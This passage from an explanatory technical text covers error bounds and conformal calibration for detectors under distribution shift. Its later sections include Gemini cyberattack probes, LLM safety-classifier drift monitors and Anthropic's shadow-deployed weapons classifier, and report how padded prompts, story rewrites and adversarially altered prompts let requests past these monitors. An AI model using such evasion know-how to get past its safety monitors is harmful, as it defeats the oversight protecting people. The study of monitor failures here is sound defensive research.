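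A larger discrepancy also makes the bound looser. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered colour saturation, the true error was 8.8%, while the bound was 15.4% with the old loss and 37.6% with the new one. On shifts of CIFAR-100, OfficeHome and the wildlife dataset iWildCam, the new bound was a vacuous 100%, even where the true error was about 25%. Marchant and colleagues thus changed the method to make its bounds safer, whereas Mishra and Liu changed it to make them tighter.

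### Test inputs chosen by an opponent

The argument that nobody chose the true rule to make h fail does not apply when an opponent chooses the inputs. Marchant and colleagues tested this case by altering up to half of the test images, changing each brightness value by at most 4 levels out of 255. Their attack searches for alterations that make h wrong while the critic, which keeps training on the altered images, still agrees with h. The critic never receives the true labels, so it cannot directly detect the new errors.

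The following results come from networks with ordinary training. Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once, so individual rows are less reliable than the overall pattern.

| Test images | Share altered | True error | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| | 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 0% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
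| | 50% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 51.9% |
| Satellite images, 2013–16 | 0% | 41.5% | 71.2% | 88.3% |
| | 50% | 68.6% | 67.2% | 90.7% |
| Entity13, new members of each class | 0% | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| | 50% | 69.7% | 44.9% | 47.0% |

The true error rose by 19 to 27 points, but the bounds hardly changed. With half of the images altered, the old loss gave an invalid bound in all four cases and the new loss in two. The new loss had the fewest failures overall at every attack size, but many bounds stayed valid because they were already very loose. On Entity13, the new loss gave a bound that was too low even without an attack.

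The success rates on natural shifts are therefore weak evidence of how well the bounds would hold for a fraud detector or a spam filter, whose opponents can adapt to the method. Capping the share of altered inputs restores a limit on the error, as the 5% cap on new traffic did earlier. If opponents can alter at most 12.5% of the newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs, a valid error bound of 19.4% for the unaltered photographs rises to 31.9% for the whole set, whatever the alterations. The measured error with 12.5% altered was 15.1%. To calculate the 19.4%, however, the operator needs a sample of unaltered test inputs.

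## Detectors in use: setting thresholds and tracking drift

Most detectors score each input, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the detector starts to flag. The held-out test in the running example measured the errors of a detector whose threshold was already fixed. *Conformal calibration* instead starts with the miss rate the operator will accept and uses a sample of *positives*, inputs the detector should flag, to find a threshold that meets that rate.

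### Choosing a threshold by rank

Suppose the operator scores 999 positives held out of training and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the detector flags every input that scores at or above the threshold, it misses the next positive with a probability of at most 1%.

The proof assumes that the 999 positives and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The detector misses the next positive only if its score is below the tenth-lowest of the other 999, which puts it among the ten lowest of all 1,000. All ranks are equally likely, so the probability of a miss is 10/1,000, and ties can only reduce it. With fewer than 99 positives, the detector would have to flag everything to guarantee 1%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives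 the same argument for *prediction sets*, sets of possible answers that contain the true one with a chosen probability.

The 1% miss rate is an average over calibration sets. A particular set may contain unusually few low-scoring positives, which makes the threshold too high. If scores are continuous, the miss rate at the chosen threshold is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and above 1.57% for one set in twenty. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) cites a general limit on the average gap between the miss rate and its target. With 999 examples, that limit is 1.7 percentage points for any target, while the actual average gap for a 1% target is about 0.25 points.

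An operator who wants 95% confidence in one particular threshold can use the fifth-lowest score instead. The miss rate then exceeds 1% only if at most four of the 999 calibration scores fall in the lowest 1% of the score distribution for positives. The binomial formula gives this a probability of 2.9%.

The proof does not limit false alarms. If the scores were random numbers, the threshold would still catch 99% of positives, but it would also flag about 99% of harmless inputs. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) compares calibration methods for software that checks face photographs against international standards and may request a retake. Separate conformal calibration for each class wrongly flagged 3.9% of acceptable photographs and requested retakes in 10.4% of cases. A simpler rule, tuned on the calibration data but without a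 conformal guarantee, wrongly flagged 1.5% and requested retakes in 7.3%.

### Calibration when the positives change

The 1% still holds when class frequencies change, as do the separate error rates for the two classes, but it can fail when the positives themselves change.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) extends the rank argument to covariate shift. It weights each calibration example by q(x)/p(x), the density ratio used in importance weighting. If we know the 1,000 inputs but not their order, the probability that a particular one is the new input is proportional to its weight rather than equal to 1/1,000. The detector may miss the new input only if the inputs that score no higher than it, including the new input itself, carry at most 1% of the total weight.

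For example, suppose telephone fraud has risen from 10% of frauds in the calibration period to 50% now. If the ten lowest calibration scores all come from the 100 telephone frauds in the sample, the old threshold misses about 10% of telephone frauds and therefore about 5% of all current frauds. Each telephone fraud gets a weight of 5 and each other fraud a weight of 5/9, for a total of about 1,000. Two telephone frauds account for the permitted 1% of the total weight, so the threshold drops from the tenth-lowest score to the second-lowest.

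Weighting makes the result more variable because it reduces the effective sample size, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. A common formula for that size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 360 instead of 999 in this example. The method also needs accurate density ratios, which are hard to estimate in high dimensions. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers cases where the test inputs depend on the calibration data, but the weights must then account for that dependence.

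Without weights, the miss rate rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of scores, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls impractical to estimate when the densities are unknown. Barber and colleagues proved a more flexible bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). For each old example, they measure the distance between the distributions of the scores before and after it swaps places with the new example, then take a weighted average of these distances. An operator can therefore give older examples less weight. If the distance grows by one percentage point for each month of age, the bound on the rise in the miss rate is 12.5 points with equal weights on two years of examples. Using only the latest six months lowers it to 3.5 points but leaves fewer examples.

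A miss depends only on whether a score falls below one threshold, so the ℋ-divergence for thresholds is enough. This is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest difference between two distributions in the share of scores below any single value. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves coverage bounds with this distance and gives an example in which the total variation bound is vacuous but the new one still supports a 90% guarantee. Samples can also provide an upper bound on the distance. A sample of 1,000 scores determines a distribution's share below every value to within 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But this requires labelled positives from Q, which the operator could use to recalibrate directly.

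Calibration can also cover a known perturbation set U(x) if the operator replaces each calibration score with the lowest score in U(x) and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these values. Any version of the next positive that an opponent submits scores at least as high as the lowest in its U(x), so the rank argument still limits misses to 1%. A proven lower bound on each of these lowest scores also works. For example, if the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and the opponent can move an input by at most 0.1, lowering the ordinary threshold by 0.2 is enough. The lowest score found by an attack is not a substitute, because other members of U(x) may score lower.

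*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers people who alter their inputs in response to the model. Part of its theory assumes that the distributions resulting from successive alterations converge in total variation, which doesn't hold for opponents who keep inventing new methods.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that needs no assumption about where the data come from, *adaptive conformal inference*. It replaces the fixed target α with a working level α_t. In the case of a detector, let err_t be 1 if it misses the t-th positive and 0 if it catches it. After each positive, the operator sets

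α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

with a small step size γ, which was 0.005 in their experiments. A miss lowers the threshold for the next positive, and a catch raises it slightly. If α_t falls below 0, the detector flags everything, and if α_t rises above 1, it flags nothing.

These rules keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ, because a detector that flags everything cannot miss and one that flags nothing cannot catch. Adding up the updates over T positives gives

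(number of misses) − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.

The right side is at most (α_1 + γ)/γ. With α and α_1 both at 1%, the detector therefore misses at most 0.01T + 3 positives, or 103 when T is 10,000. Gibbs and Candès state a two-sided bound, which also limits how far the number of misses can fall below the target and therefore has 199 in place of 3.

This holds for any sequence of positives, even one an opponent chooses, but it controls only the long-run miss rate. If an opponent gets three positives past the detector at the start, α_t falls to −0.00485, and the detector flags everything, including harmless inputs, until it has caught another 97 positives. An opponent could also submit 10,000 obvious positives, which would raise α_t to 0.51, and then get about 100 difficult ones through in a row. The overall miss rate would still be about 1%.

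The method also needs the true label after every step. Gibbs and Candès tested it on forecasts of stock-price volatility, where the true value is known the next day. With a fixed working level, coverage fell far below the 90% target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. Feedback is slower in fraud detection, since a missed fraud may be discovered only when a customer complains. If the operator checks only flagged payments, every recorded fraud is one the detector caught, so α_t keeps rising and would reach 10% from a start of 1% after 1,800 recorded frauds.

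Later work addresses the speed of adjustment. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds over shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift, but these bounds translate into coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the working level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how past data enter the current prediction set. Its coverage theorem again concerns the long-run rate.

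In November 2026, Gui and colleagues determined how far a strict long-run guarantee on the observed miss rate pushes the true miss rate from its target when the data turn out to be exchangeable. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1% will typically miss between 90 and 110 of 10,000 positives. Any rule that keeps the count much closer to 100 has to compensate for chance by moving a threshold that was already right. If the observed rate after T positives must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target, then the sum of the gaps between the true miss rate and the target over those positives must grow at least as fast as T^max(1/2, β) in the worst case.

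Ordinary calibration has a total gap of order √T, so the guarantee does not worsen the rate for β up to 1/2. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step has β = 1, and its threshold never settles. Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate by using the ordinary threshold and overriding it only when the count would otherwise leave the permitted range. They also allow different limits on each side of the target, and the looser limit then determines the rate. An operator who wants a strict cap on misses, and doesn't mind having too few, can therefore avoid the worse rate.

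### Alarms that need no labels

When labels arrive late or never, an operator can still check whether the inputs or scores have changed. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023) do this in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* with a binomial bound like Langford's. They use a sample of P to calculate lower limits on the share of inputs for which the network's confidence exceeds each of ten levels. They then compare these limits with the shares in the latest window of inputs and use a statistical test to decide whether the shortfalls justify an alarm. The monitor doesn't need the original sample again, which makes it about 100,000 times faster than the best earlier methods. But errors that the network makes with its usual confidence don't trigger the alarm.

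*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a similar monitor on four classifiers that detect harmful requests to language models. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first scores in the stream. The four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random orderings and two window sizes gave 800 streams. In 694 of them (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the alarm came after about 40 new prompts on average.

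Leong cautions that the test measures whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not whether the classifier has become less accurate. The alarm will go off even when the classifier correctly gives harmful prompts high scores. For one kind of shift, shortening the prompts had removed the harmful passage from most of them, so the monitor was largely responding to harmless text. When prompts had been altered to make one classifier score them as safe, that classifier's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, though these runs reused only 22 prompts.

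Harmless but varied traffic also caused errors. On a mixture of ordinary conversation, code and creative writing, one monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample of such traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

Leong also tried weighted conformal calibration after an alarm, with a target coverage of 90%, meaning that the prediction set should contain the true label for 90% of prompts.

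| Classifier | Before the shift | On paraphrased harmful prompts | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The method estimated density ratios by training a second classifier to separate old prompts from new ones. For three of the four detectors, this classifier separated them perfectly, so every calibration weight fell to the same minimum and the calibration barely changed. Reducing the features to 32 dimensions helped on another shift, a collection of real attempts to get around safeguards, where Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. The theorem's premises failed in any case because the change was not a pure covariate shift. The calibration prompts were all harmless, and the later ones were all labeled "harmful".

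### Malware over time

Malware detectors provide a longer record of change because researchers can sort archived programs by date. *DRMD* (2025) sets out three rules for a fair test: training programs must be older than test programs, each test must use programs from a single period, and the share of malware must be realistic. Breaking these rules makes a detector look better than it is. According to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), TESSERACT, a well-known study of Android malware detectors, found results inflated in this way.

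TESSERACT also introduced the *area under time*, which averages a detector's performance over successive periods. This average can hide how well the detector performs now. If performance falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5, the area under time is 0.7, although current performance is 0.5.

*LAMDA* (2025) trained Android malware detectors on two years of apps and tested them on apps from three periods: the same two years, 2016–2017, and 2018–2025. The detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flags that were correct, declined over the years. The false-alarm rate stayed low and stable, probably because ordinary apps changed less. If the share of malware was similar throughout, the decline must have come mainly from missed malware. Exchangeability thus failed for malware, which attackers control, and roughly held for ordinary apps, so only a guarantee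 on the false-alarm rate could have lasted.

Drift alarms don't necessarily track the loss of accuracy. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, trained decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024, a malware dataset, and measured how much the trees' rules changed. They compared several combinations of a measure of change and a way of dividing time with the fall in accuracy. Only one combination, which compared the importance of features across fixed two-month periods, correlated positively with the loss for every pair of families.

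These datasets contain real programs in the order they appeared, which makes them better evidence than artificial shifts. But tests on them are still retrospective and use labels that an operator might not have had at the time.

### Probes on long prompts

Developers of language models use detectors to find requests for help with serious crimes. One kind that needs little compute is an *activation probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with large amounts of computer code.

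| Detector | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Misses, automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
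| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks. The researchers made the long ones by inserting harmful requests into code, so the labels followed from how the attacks were made. For the attention probe, the share of attacks scoring below the threshold was 78 percentage points higher for long attacks than for short ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two score distributions was therefore at least 0.78, and no guarantee based on short attacks could have been useful for long ones. The exchangeability assumption failed because prompt length changed, even though the meaning of "harmful" stayed the same.

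Averaging over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average over each run of ten *tokens* (words or parts of words) and uses the highest one. This recovered most of the lost performance without training on long prompts, which Kramár and colleagues found made training 22 times as expensive. The MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts, so a miss rate should not be read alone.

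The last column of the table covers a different problem, attacks that a language model rewrote as parts of a story. A second automated check confirmed that the answers were harmful. There is no list of permitted rewordings, so no one could have certified the probes over a bounded perturbation set. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

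These results informed Google's use of probes in Gemini, but the test sets only approximate deployment. The ordinary prompts came from real users and were padded to make them long, whereas the attacks came from experts and automated methods. The false-alarm rates are therefore closer to field data than the miss rates.

### What live traffic reveals

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic ran on live traffic to find attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the detector scored conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a *shadow deployment*, meaning that it did not affect the answers. A probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

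An earlier paper reported 0.38% for the previous generation of the system. But Cunningham and colleagues list 0.073% for that system in their own comparison, so the new design probably accounts for only a small part of the difference.

The flag rate puts an upper bound on the false-alarm rate without any labels, because every false alarm is a flag. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate that month was at most about 0.05%. The flag rate does not bound the miss rate. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a detector that caught every harmful conversation would have a flag rate only 0.001 percentage points higher than one that caught none. Timely feedback is the missing premise here, because a person who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

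An operator could check for missed harmful conversations by labelling a random sample of unflagged ones, but when harm is rare, the sample must be very large. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. If reviewers check 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones, the binomial bound limits missed harmful conversations to 0.03% of unflagged traffic. That is three times the assumed share of harmful conversations, so the detector could still be missing all of them. Showing that it misses at most 1% of harmful conversations would take about three million labelled unflagged conversations, none of them harmful.
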